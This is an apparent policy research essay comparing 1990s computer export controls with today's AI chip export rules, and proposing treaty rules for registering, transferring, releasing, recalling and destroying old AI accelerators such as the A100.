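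The result depended heavily on the delay. Manufacturers often made 70 to 90 per cent of a workstation's lifetime sales in its first two years, so Goodman and colleagues conceded that some models might be uncontrollable after only one year. With a one-year delay, the formula produces the jump to 7,600 earlier, in 1996.

To find the ceiling, they asked military engineers for the least powerful computer on which each program would still be useful. Many engineers found this hard to answer because they were used to asking for more computing power. The study took only about three months, which left time to interview the teams behind only a small fraction of some 700 defence applications. The researchers found that one group of demanding applications, including the design of acoustic sensors and the processing of radar images, needed 7,000 to 8,000 Mtops. Another group, which included military weather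 forecasting and simulations of nuclear blasts, needed 10,000 to 15,000. Many of the research and testing programs needed less than 1,000.

A threshold between about 4,200 and 7,000 Mtops would therefore have been enforceable in 1995 while still protecting both groups. Goodman and colleagues recommended recalculating it at least once a year. The floor would rise as computers improved, and better algorithms would reduce the computing power each existing application needed.

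### When the floor passed the ceiling

The administration set the threshold for civilian buyers at 7,000 Mtops in January 1996. The study forecast that the floor would pass that level within about a year, after which no enforceable threshold would be low enough to protect the applications at 7,000. Goodman and colleagues accepted that controls could no longer keep such applications from anyone, and looked for applications that needed more computing power and still justified the policy. They had already given up on controlling computers for codebreaking and the design of basic nuclear weapons.

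Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that export controls on computers were still viable but much weaker. They found it had become harder to identify applications that were extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and impossible without a computer that governments could still control.

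In practice, the administration based the threshold on the market. In August 2000 it chose 28,000 Mtops because it expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 Mtops to be widely available early the next year. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers up to the new level, but GAO found only 22 in the President's justification to Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported that computers at or below the latest threshold, 190,000 Mtops, could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that the market and the limits of export control, rather than military uses, had determined that threshold.

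GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also questioned the floor itself, criticising the Stanford study for calling machines uncontrollable without empirical evidence. The study's estimate of how many units made a model hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand, and it never calculated what tracking them would cost. These criticisms are fair, although officials in 1995 had little better evidence.

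Nobody in the executive branch had assessed what hostile countries would do with the released machines. The Energy Department completed a study of the nuclear risks in June 1998, two and a half years after the change. It found that India and Pakistan might now make better use of computers in the 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops range, because their nuclear tests that May had given them data. Civilian buyers in both countries had been able to get computers at that level without a licence since 1996.

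Raising the threshold also meant the government knew less about where computers went. It issued 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and only 42 in 1997. Exporters had to keep their own records of larger sales, but GAO found that the information they reported was incomplete. They also had to decide whether a buyer in China or Russia was civilian or military. In one case, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. American officials were supposed to visit exported machines, but in January 2002 they still had more than 700 checks to do in China, where the Chinese government controlled the schedule.

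The last big increase in the threshold relied on a forecast that proved wrong. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and the President's report named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted the companies that May and found that only Unisys was making them. Some of the others saw no market for such powerful servers. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply itself, and its officials said it lacked the resources. Exporters are an obvious source of information about the market, but they profit from higher thresholds.

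The other Wassenaar members kept their threshold at 28,000, so American companies could sell machines that were almost seven times as fast without a licence. State Department officials worried that acting alone would make later agreements harder to reach.

### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

By this time, engineers could build a powerful system from computers that export controls didn't cover. A cluster of workstations could share a job over ordinary network cables, and anyone could download free software to coordinate them. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues considered letting such clusters set the floor but decided against it. The connections between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside a supercomputer. Clusters therefore did well on jobs that split into nearly independent parts, such as image analysis, but poorly on weather prediction. In most of the cases Goodman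 and colleagues cite, adding machines beyond the first 8 to 12 barely increased speed.

They still expected clusters of uncontrolled computers to handle about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programs they had examined, at some level of adequacy. The regulations were no use for judging a cluster because there was no approved way to calculate its CTP.

By 2000, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the new threshold for single machines. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". GAO concluded that controls on individual computers were ineffective. It recommended that the Commerce Department convene experts to find an alternative, and that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures the United States needed.

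The Energy Department agreed to the expert panel. Commerce and Defense broadly accepted GAO's findings on clusters but rejected both recommendations, saying they were already reviewing the issues. When GAO asked for documents describing these reviews, neither department provided any.

The argument continued in 2002, when the State Department maintained that clustering had made it impossible to control fast computers effectively. But a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 had found that clusters did not match the capabilities of a single fast machine. Scientists at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, had told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because people had to do by hand much of the work that a manufacturer's software would automate.

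In 2000, GAO cited clusters as evidence that the controls were failing, but in 2002 it cited the shortcomings of clusters as a reason not to relax the controls. These positions are compatible, because a country that could assemble the necessary processing power might still save a lot of work by buying a finished machine. The amount of work saved depends on the software available at the time, and newer methods have made slow connections much less of an obstacle to AI training.

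### AI chips and performance density

The United States began controlling AI chips as a category in October 2022, under an entry in its export regulations numbered 3A090. The entry originally covered chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 for China, which had the A100's arithmetic speed but slower connections. CSIS (2025), a Washington research institute, observes that the company went on supplying Chinese customers with slightly weaker chips. The 2022 rule exempted chips with slow connections, much as Goodman and colleagues had discounted clusters because of their slow networks.

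A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the connection speed from the test and added performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The main control now covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Some weaker data-centre chips fell in a lower band with lighter rules.

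The density test closed an obvious loophole. A manufacturer using the H100's technology could make a 240-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of about 4,670, just under the limit, and three or four of these would match an H100. The new rule would cover these chips, however, because their performance density would be over 19.

| Chip | TPP | Area, mm² | Performance density | Covered by the 2023 entry |
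|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |

Density is a rough guide to a chip's generation, because newer manufacturing methods fit more computing into the same area. The test therefore exempts old chips like the V100 and covers small new ones, even though age is not one of its criteria. It does not stop a buyer from pooling thousands of V100s.

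The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, showed that the scores still left out memory speed. Its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, but the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reported that it was about 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running trained models, which depends heavily on memory speed.

The A100 is only 4 per cent above the TPP threshold and about 2 per cent above the density threshold, so raising both thresholds slightly would release it from the main control. The thresholds do not appear to have changed. The January 2026 relaxation changed how licence applications are treated, but chips that qualify for it still need a licence. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the relaxation opened the way for sales of the H200 to China, where the H20 had been the most powerful chip that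 companies could legally buy.

Licensing older chips case by case has an advantage over raising the threshold, because the government still learns who is buying them. In the 1990s, it lost much of its information about computer buyers when it stopped requiring licences for older computers.

If the TPP threshold had doubled every 13 months since October 2022, as the Mtops threshold did in the 1990s, it would now be about 70,000. That would release even the B300 from controls, since it scores about 40,000 at 16 bits. The threshold has surely stayed the same partly because AI chips are easier to control at the source. Dozens of companies made workstations in the 1990s, whereas Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and few factories can make them.

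The two-year rule of Goodman and colleagues would probably have classed the A100 as uncontrollable in 2022, when the United States began to control it. The chip was already two years old, small, numerous and widely sold inside other companies' servers. Yet in June 2026, Chinese buyers were still paying much more for A100s than buyers elsewhere, probably in large part because of the controls.

Goodman and colleagues regarded such a premium as a sign that controls were working, but GAO found that their study lacked this kind of evidence. Officials could track the premium for each model. If it disappeared while buyers still wanted the chip, they would have good reason to think the control had stopped working.

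## Rules for taking working chips off the accounts

Export officials in the 1990s could stop controlling older computers essentially only by raising the threshold. A chip register could be more selective, with separate rules for transfer, exemption and release. People who disagree about the dangers of AI could probably still agree on rules for transfer and exemption. Rules for release would be harder to agree on, because they depend on what the accounts are supposed to prevent.

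### Transfer

Suppose a company in one member country sells 800 used A100s to a company in another. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the coalition's technical body would have to approve the sale in advance, and it would normally approve sales between members. Inspectors could watch the move, and the body could demand records of who held the chips at each stage. In an emergency, a government could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable, and the body would then check that the move had happened as reported.

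The draft doesn't specify the bookkeeping, but the IAEA's export account would work well here. From the day of dispatch, the 800 chips would be listed on a transit account in the seller's name. The buyer would count them on arrival and report their serial numbers. If only 797 arrived, the buyer would take responsibility for those, and the seller would have to explain what happened to the other three.

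Before the seller's entry closes, somebody independent of the seller and the buyer has to check that working chips have reached the declared address, because the two can file matching false reports. A government that wanted 800 undeclared chips could have one state-owned company report selling them to another but ship 800 dead boards with the right labels. The buyer would confirm the delivery, and the accounts would balance. Running a short test calculation on a random sample would expose the dead boards.

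The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling to China by checking where chips are. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Such transfers include resales, so the bill seems to reach many second-hand sales abroad. It would not cover a sale between two American companies. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act, with a final text expected in December.

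The mechanism could be a site inspection, a statement from the company or a location signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement would not expose the fake sale of 800 chips. Inspections would be better, but the bill describes them only as "periodic". Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners who know the date of a visit can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The objection is sound, and such owners could also borrow chips to stand in for missing ones.

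Location signals rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a request and times the reply. Only this chip can produce the correct reply, because it requires a secret key stored inside the chip. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server.

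The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is not strong evidence by itself.

Nvidia's later actions support it. Customers can already use the company's Fleet Intelligence tool to prove the identity and location of their chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported on 30 November that Nvidia would make the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs. The records feed into Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia also checks some customers' sites after shipment. The tool covers more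 than 100,000 GPUs, equal to about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted.

Retired chips are the hardest to check in this way. Koopmanschap and Barten note that legacy chips lack built-in security, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners can decline to update a chip's firmware. A chip stored in a crate cannot respond to a check at all. Aarne and Petrie suggest that new devices log when they are switched on and off, so that owners have to explain any gaps. Inspectors would still have to check most used A100s in person.

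### Buyers outside the agreement

The Scher draft presumes that the technical body will refuse sales to countries that have not joined, so a determined non-member would buy through a member. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. American lawmakers worry in particular about intermediaries in Southeast Asia. A member that receives chips should therefore stay accountable for them until another member confirms that it has them.

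Renting chips to an outside customer is safer than shipping them. The Scher draft lets people in non-member countries use members' chips remotely because the chips remain under monitoring, although the members could ban this too. An owner with spare A100s could then rent them to a foreign customer without shipping anything.

Another possibility is to sell chips that stop working unless a trusted body regularly renews their licence. Aarne and Petrie propose this for chips with their guarantee processor. If somebody noticed that such a chip had gone missing, the body could refuse the next renewal. But an ordinary A100 has no such mechanism. Aarne and Petrie also concede that verification alone cannot stop a determined buyer from smuggling chips out of the authorities' reach, and think only careful vetting of buyers could.

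Even sales between members carry some risk, because members can leave. Scher and colleagues are more lenient about sales of chips than about sales of chipmaking machines, because chips typically last only a few years. That estimate is probably too optimistic, given how well the used V100s in Cao and colleagues' cluster held up. A country could buy up old chips while it is a member, then withdraw from the agreement and keep most of that capacity for years.

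### Exempting small holdings

A good exemption would free owners who could do little harm and stop applying as soon as they could do more. The Scher draft has most of the parts. It counts chips together if they are in the same place, if they work on the same job, or if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. A rule based on this and on the draft's 16-H100 threshold would exempt a holding as long as

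total speed ≤ 16 H100-equivalents, and total memory ≤ 1,280 gigabytes

The draft's wording seems to let one owner keep many separate sets of chips just under these limits, as long as nobody links them. It would be safer to add up all the chips that one person or company controls, in every building, plus any chips linked to theirs.

For A100s, the memory limit is the tighter one and would let an owner hold up to 32 of the 40-gigabyte version or 16 of the 80-gigabyte version. If the owner bought one more server, connected the chips to a neighbour's or moved them into a declared data centre, all the chips would return to full accounting, not just the excess.

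The rule must also cover owners who split a large cluster into small lots. The draft forbids members to break up clusters so that they no longer count as clusters. A literal reading could block the ordinary resale of a retired data centre in pieces. A more workable version would allow the sale but keep every chip on the register under its buyer's name.

Governments also need to detect buyers who rebuild a cluster through small purchases. Scher and colleagues propose that governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which means four or more A100s. A buyer could stay under that threshold by purchasing three at a time and have 51 after 17 purchases, so governments should add up each buyer's purchases over a year or more. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every loose chip because they expect few to remain once all the clusters are on record. That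 may be true at first, but not after owners begin retiring hardware. If 2 per cent of the million or so A100s and A800s sold in 2022 and 2023 went to small owners, there would be about 20,000 loose chips, twice as many as in the cluster on eBay.

The IAEA's national cap on exempt material would not work for chips. Its limit of one kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of what a bomb takes, so a state could collect all its exempt plutonium and still be well short. A 10^24 FLOP run in 90 days needs 325 H100s, and an eighth of that is about 41, so a similar cap on chips would leave room for only two full-sized exempt holdings in a whole country. Any realistic number of exempt chips would be dangerous if collected, so the exemption's safety depends on how well the authorities can spot somebody collecting them. Small owners could be excused from routine inspections, but they should still have to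 register their chips and report sales.

Consumer graphics cards are a harder case because there are so many of them. Aarne and Petrie would exempt them but suggest spot checks on distributors, who would have to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. They also suggest a small tax on features that make cards useful in clusters, such as fast networking. They accept that criminals could still use a few cards to run or adapt models, but expect that criminals won't have access to powerful models. That expectation is not very reassuring, because anyone can already download models that take up a terabyte.

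### Five rules for releasing a chip

None of the proposals contains a rule for releasing obsolete chips. The table applies five possible rules to the V100 and the A100, with cut-offs chosen only for illustration.

| Rule | Release a type of chip when | V100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed performance line | its TPP is below 4,800 | Released | Stays, by 4% |
| Line tied to newer chips | it has less than a tenth of a B300's 16-bit speed | Released | Stays, at 13% |
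| Share of the installed base | it supplies less than 5% of world capacity | Released | Released, at about 2% |
| Fixed age | six years have passed since its launch | Released | Released in May 2026 |
| Total capacity | all surviving chips together could not do 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | Stays | Stays |

A fixed performance line is the easiest rule to apply, since owners can look up a chip's score and see whether it falls below the line. The cut-off in the table comes from the American export control, which the A100 only just exceeds, so a small concession in a negotiation could take every A100 in the world off the accounts. An owner could also get an A100 under the line by running it 5 per cent slower, so the rule would have to use the speed the chip was designed for. A fixed line also doesn't account for better algorithms.

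A threshold tied to the speed of newer chips rises automatically, which avoids repeated negotiations. The A100 has 13 per cent of the B300's speed, but it would fall below a one-tenth threshold once the comparison used a chip more than 3.2 times as fast as an H100. It would also fall below if officials measured speed in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the A100 does not support. The B300 is twice as fast in that format, so the A100's score would drop to about 6 per cent. Either change would remove a million chips from the register even though their capabilities had not changed.

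The rule based on share depends on the A100's share of total capacity, which has to be estimated. The A100s and A800s sold in 2022 and 2023 supply about 320,000 H100-equivalents. The H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024, together with the B300s sold in one quarter of 2025, supply about 5 million. The A100's share was therefore no more than 6 per cent in late 2025, and it has since fallen to roughly 2 per cent because total capacity has grown about 2.6-fold. Including A100s sold before 2022 would raise the estimate, but including the many other chips missing from the total would lower it.

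Without a further condition, a rule based on share would exempt a brand-new chip from accounting on its first day, because new chips also start with almost no share. A manufacturer could also sell one design as ten slightly different models, each with a tenth of the share. Scher and colleagues reject the reasoning behind such a rule altogether, arguing that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their proportion of the total stock.

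A chip's age is easy to check but is a poor guide to how dangerous the chip is. Under a six-year rule, the A100 would have left the register in May 2026, a month before James reported that the price of A100 servers in China had tripled. The rule would also have to count from the date each chip was made. If it counted from the design's launch, a factory could keep making A100s that never entered the accounts.

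The test of total capacity asks what would happen if somebody collected all the surviving chips of one type. If a tenth of the remaining A100s and A800s from 2022 and 2023 have failed each year, about 670,000 still work:

1,020,000 × 0.9^4 ≈ 670,000

A forbidden run takes 1,030 A100s, so the surviving chips could do 650 such runs at once. At the same failure rate, breakage alone would take about sixty years to reduce their number to 1,030. Under the test, even the V100 would stay on the register, because Epoch AI estimates that about 650,000 V100s were still working in late 2024.

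This is too strict as it stands, because no cheat could get hold of every A100 in the world. A fairer version would include q, the share of the surviving chips that one cheat might plausibly collect. A type could be released if

q × (surviving chips) < (chips needed for the forbidden run)

If q is 1 per cent, the cheat gets 6,700 A100s and the type stays on the register. If q is 0.1 per cent, the cheat gets 670, which is too few, so the type can come off the register. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, 670 chips will be enough within about five months, and the release will no longer be justified.

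The rules give different results because the same A100s are about 2 per cent of the world's computing capacity but 650 times what a forbidden training run takes. The share of world capacity is the right test if the danger lies in falling behind the most advanced AI, and the comparison with a training run is the right test if it lies in AI that reaches some fixed level of ability.

### A moving frontier or a fixed danger

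Aarne and Petrie think it will probably be enough to govern the most advanced AI at any given time. They accept that better algorithms let people do more with less computation, but the same improvements usually help developers with large clusters too, so whoever has the most compute should stay ahead. The leaders can use their more capable models to build defences, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them. A given model should therefore be less dangerous by the time somebody can train it on old chips than it was when it was new.

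Scher and colleagues worry about capabilities that are dangerous no matter what anyone else has. They argue that if the computation needed to reach such capabilities kept falling threefold a year, even ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The computation needed can also fall suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another such invention would reduce the 1,030 A100s needed for a forbidden run to about 143, perhaps with little warning.

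If algorithms improve threefold a year and the world's computing capacity grows 3.3 times a year, a cluster of old chips becomes 27 times as useful in three years while its share of world capacity shrinks 36-fold. Both sides can accept these numbers, but Aarne and Petrie's argument relies on the shrinking share and the opposing argument relies on the growing usefulness.

Aarne and Petrie's argument is strongest where defence is quick and cheap. Scher and colleagues reply that attack may be easier than defence in some fields, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders should eventually win, they may be too late. For example, it may one day be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but attackers could have capable models before that work is finished.

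The time the defenders have depends on how fast algorithms improve. Engineers could repair many software flaws in the 7 to 26 months before the eBay cluster could train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Preparing hospitals and vaccine factories for a new disease would surely take longer.

The frontier argument also holds only if the frontier keeps moving. The Scher draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, so law-abiding developers could not use their larger clusters to stay ahead. Someone with a secret warehouse of A100s could then overtake them. The more strictly an agreement limits new training, the less its members can rely on Aarne and Petrie's reasoning when they release old chips.

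If the draft's restrictions on research worked perfectly, the leaders would stop moving further ahead of old chips, so those chips would not become any safer. The A100 would still fail the total capacity test.

The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to watch the state of the art, tighten the limits on unguarded clusters if these prove more dangerous than expected, and relax the limits if oversight works well or defences improve. Nvidia similarly wants Congress to adapt export limits "as technology advances", according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), but the company's statement does not specify a direction. The limits should usually rise on the frontier view, but fall if the danger is fixed.

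The fixed-danger view deserves more weight in deciding whether to release a chip, mainly because keeping a harmless chip on a list is almost no burden, whereas a dangerous chip that has left the list may be impossible to find. Aarne and Petrie's argument is still a good reason for inspectors to spend most of their time on the newest and largest clusters.

### Between full accounting and release

An agreement can set a level of oversight for A100s between inspecting every chip and dropping them all from the accounts. Under full accounting, chips stay in declared facilities and inspectors monitor their work. The first reduction would be to stop monitoring that work but keep visiting a random sample of chips. On such visits, Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors check that a chip without their guarantee processor has not become part of a powerful unregistered cluster.

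These visits could require fairly few checks. With 670,000 A100s on the list, about 160 random checks a year would give a 90 per cent chance of noticing that a batch of 9,600 was missing. For the same chance of noticing the loss of 1,030, enough for one forbidden run, inspectors would need about 1,500 checks a year.

The lightest step would be to keep the chip listed without routine inspections. The owner would give its serial number and location, confirm them once a year and report any sale. Inspectors would keep the right to visit if something looked wrong. The list would contain errors, because owners lose track of equipment they no longer value, and a dishonest owner could easily lie. Even so, investigators looking for a missing batch would know who had it last. This is the main attraction of Aarne and Petrie's proposal to set a low threshold for registration.

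A recall would be very difficult without such a list. If the members released the A100 completely and later changed their minds, they would have to find 99.85 per cent of the 670,000 surviving chips, all but 1,030, to rule out a forbidden run within 90 days. Epoch AI could trace only 78 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and most of those chips are newer and belong to large firms. Aarne and Petrie themselves say that recalling consumer graphics cards would probably be impractical once they are in circulation without controls.

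With a list, a recall could follow the same steps as the first registration. The technical body would announce the type of chip, and owners would have a fixed period to move their chips to a declared facility or sell them to the authorities. The Scher draft gives countries 120 days to gather their clusters at the start, and the same period seems reasonable here. Inspectors would then visit owners who had not replied. Recalling a type before a shortage would be much cheaper than during one. Buying all 670,000 chips would cost about $1.3 billion at the used price of $1,900 that Cao and colleagues found for the 40-gigabyte version in March 2026, but $6.7 billion at the roughly $10,000 that buyers in China were paying in June.

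The members would also need to agree in advance on what triggers a recall, such as a new training method that greatly reduces the number of chips needed or a sudden rise in the price of old chips. The Scher draft lets the head of the technical body lower the 16-H100 limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100s as a possible lower limit. At that limit, owners of two servers of 80-gigabyte A100s would have to bring them in, while owners of one could keep it.

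An emergency change of this kind lasts only thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China would each have a veto there. If a chip's release were permanent, either country could therefore block its recall. It would be better to make every release temporary, say for two years, and require the council's approval to extend it, so that a veto would put the chips back on the accounts.

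## Destroying, disabling or storing a chip

An owner who cannot get an old chip released from the accounts can still destroy it, disable it or keep it in storage under inspection. The Scher draft forbids owners to destroy chips without oversight, and lets the technical body approve methods for destroying a chip or making it "permanently inoperable". Both terms need definitions, which should depend on what parts of a chip somebody could still use after the rest is ruined.

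### The parts worth salvaging

An H100 does its arithmetic in the logic die, a single piece of silicon about 28 millimetres across that contains 80 billion transistors. Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside it. Each stack is a pile of thin memory chips that measures roughly 10 by 11 millimetres and holds 16 gigabytes. The manufacturer bonds the die and the stacks to a thin layer of wiring inside a package, then solders the package to a circuit board that supplies power and connects it to the server.

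The logic die is the hardest part to replace, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Memory stacks are also scarce, since two or three companies dominate production. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors monitor the production of memory and packages as well as logic dies. Someone with a secret chip factory might want old memory stacks, although removing them intact from a package and bonding them to a new die would take specialised equipment.

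Circuit boards are much easier to make, but repairers need them. Chinese workshops already rebuild banned cards using chips from dead boards. An owner could honestly destroy 1,000 processors, keep their boards and use them to revive other processors whose boards had failed. Cases, cables and power supplies are much less of a problem because they fit many kinds of computer. The Scher draft bans the salvage and resale of all components unless the technical body allows it, so a published list of harmless parts would save owners money at little risk.

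A chip also needs firmware, the basic software that starts and controls it. Erasing the firmware achieves little, because anyone with a copy can reinstall it. The chip's identity is harder to replace. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature before running it. If a repairer moves the processor to another board, the keys move with it but the printed serial number stays on the old board, so a register that recorded only the board's number could lose track of a working chip.

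A destruction standard must therefore require destroying the logic die and every memory stack. It should normally require destroying the board too, unless the technical body decides that repairers have no use for it.

### Protecting data and ending function

Most standards for destroying electronics are meant to protect the data on them. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the American standards agency NIST, defines sanitisation as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". This is much like "practicably irrecoverable" in the nuclear rules, except that it applies to information. Owners can meet the definition by erasing a device or deleting the key to its encrypted contents. The device still works afterwards, and many owners sanitise it so they can sell it. A certificate that an A100 has been sanitised is therefore no evidence that the chip has been destroyed.

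The *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has the same purpose. It lets users sanitise magnetic tape by exposing it to a strong magnetic field, cutting it into particles of about 2 millimetres, or burning it at over 650°C. The magnetic field would be useless on an AI chip. The manual also requires users to remove labels showing what a device was used for, whereas chip inspectors would want to record every identifying mark before destruction.

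An earlier edition, NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014), applied the 2-millimetre limit to solid-state devices, including ordinary memory chips and FPGAs (chips that users can reconfigure for different calculations). That comes close to covering AI accelerators. The limit has to be small for memory because a fragment can still hold readable data. It is probably stricter than necessary for ending a chip's function, since a fragment of a processor cannot do the processor's work.

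*Defense Demilitarization* (2022), a US Defense Department manual on disposing of military property, is a better model because it is meant to stop equipment from working. It assigns each item a code. Under code D, workers must destroy the whole item to "prevent restoration or repair to a usable condition". Under code C, they must destroy only its "key points", the parts that the item needs in order to work and that nobody could feasibly restore. Code E is for items that workers must destroy by a particular method, such as melting, or reduce to debris of a stated size, such as 1 millimetre.

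An AI server would fit code C, with the accelerators as its key points, and the accelerators themselves would fit code E. Under the DoD manual, workers who cannot identify an item's key points treat the whole item as code D, which is a sensible default.

The manual applies to both working and broken equipment. The Defense Demilitarization Program Office's *Defense Demilitarization Procedural Guidance* (2022), which accompanies it, states that tanks and aircraft the military has used for target practice must still be properly demilitarised, even though they usually have holes in them. Accelerators that owners report as failed should get the same treatment, since a chip that doesn't start may need only a new resistor.

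### Crushing, shredding, grinding and melting

Several methods would ruin an accelerator, but they differ in what they leave behind. The speeds below are rough because they depend on the machine and on how much workers dismantle first.

| Method | What might survive | Speed | Recovery of metals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing in a press | Memory stacks and parts of the board | A few boards at a time | Nearly complete |
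| Coarse shredding, to several centimetres | Whole dies and memory stacks | Tonnes an hour | Good |
| Fine shredding, to 2 mm | Nothing usable | Much slower | Some precious metal lost as dust |
| Grinding away the silicon | The circuit board | One chip at a time | Good |
| Smelting | Nothing usable | Tonnes an hour, at a large plant | Good for copper and precious metals |

DoD prefers industrial shredding for large quantities. It warns that fire alone may not destroy an item, so workers have to inspect the remains and burn them again if necessary. An ordinary fire would not melt silicon, which melts at about 1,400°C. The fire would very probably ruin the fine wiring on a die, but the die might still look intact, which would make it harder for an inspector to certify that the chip no longer works.

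Drilling a hole in each processor is quick and cheap, and it would almost certainly crack the die or short-circuit its power supply. But a hole is weaker evidence of destruction than a die in pieces, because manufacturers design large chips to tolerate some defects. The H100's die, for example, has 144 processing blocks, of which Nvidia uses at most 132 so that it can sell chips with a few bad ones. Drilling through the die also leaves the memory stacks untouched.

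The right size for the pieces follows from the size of the parts. If a machine cut the silicon into perfect squares, the results would be:

| Size of piece | Pieces per H100 logic die | Transistors per piece | Pieces per memory stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 8 | 9.8 billion | about 1 |
| 5 mm | 33 | 2.5 billion | 4 |
| 2 mm | 204 | 390 million | 28 |

A 10-millimetre limit on fragment size would destroy the logic die but could leave a memory stack nearly whole. A 5-millimetre limit would break up both. Anyone trying to use a 5-millimetre fragment of the die would have to reconnect its severed wiring and supply it with power, and would get at most a thirty-third of an H100.

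Destroying the cluster of 9,600 A100s on eBay would be manageable. An eight-chip A100 server weighs about 120 kilograms, so the 1,200 servers weigh nearly 150 tonnes. A shredder that handled one tonne an hour would need about four working weeks. If workers removed the processor packages first, and each weighed 100 grams, less than a tonne would need fine shredding, and the owner could sell the remaining harmless parts. But at ten minutes a chip, removing the packages would take ten technicians about four weeks, much longer than the shredding itself.

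The main expense would be the value of the chips. At the used price of $1,900 that Cao and colleagues found for the smaller A100, the cluster's chips are worth about $18 million. Even at $50 a chip, destroying them would cost $480,000, less than 3 per cent of their value. Selling the metal would recover a little of the cost. Smelters can extract copper, gold, silver and palladium from shredded boards, while the silicon ends up in the slag. Coarse shredding followed by smelting would therefore recover metal and leave no usable silicon, provided everything reached the furnace.

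Fine shredders would need testing on real accelerators. NSA (2021) evaluates machines for its approved list on a random assortment of the solid-state devices they are supposed to destroy. An accelerator with a metal lid and a heavy board is much tougher than a memory card, so approval for shredding memory cards should not count as approval for shredding accelerators.

### A definition for chips

A chip is practicably irrecoverable when restoring its logic die or memory to use, with or without parts from other chips, would take more effort than getting a replacement. The definition covers each part separately because someone could cheat by combining the working parts of several ruined chips.

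Workers on a shredding line need a more concrete rule. For today's chips, a reasonable one would limit pieces of the logic die and memory to 5 millimetres across and require debris from many chips to be mixed together. The NSA already calls for sanitising devices in bulk and mixing the remains. Where available, a machine that shreds to 2 millimetres would leave a wide margin for error.

The limit would have to change with chip design. Some manufacturers now split a processor into several small dies, and one of these could pass intact through a shredder that would break up an H100. The limit could be set at half the width of the smallest useful die or memory stack, so that every useful die or stack would end up in at least four pieces.

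A disabled chip should count as "permanently inoperable" only if repairing it would cost at least as much as buying a new one. Otherwise, the technical body could certify a chip that somebody could still repair and use after it had left the accounts.

### Disablement

Disabling a chip stops it from working but leaves it in one piece. DoD does something similar with equipment it gives to museums. Workers make the equipment unserviceable but preserve its value for display, and someone must finish destroying it when the museum no longer wants it. A disabled chip should likewise stay on the register until someone destroys it, though it can get lighter inspection.

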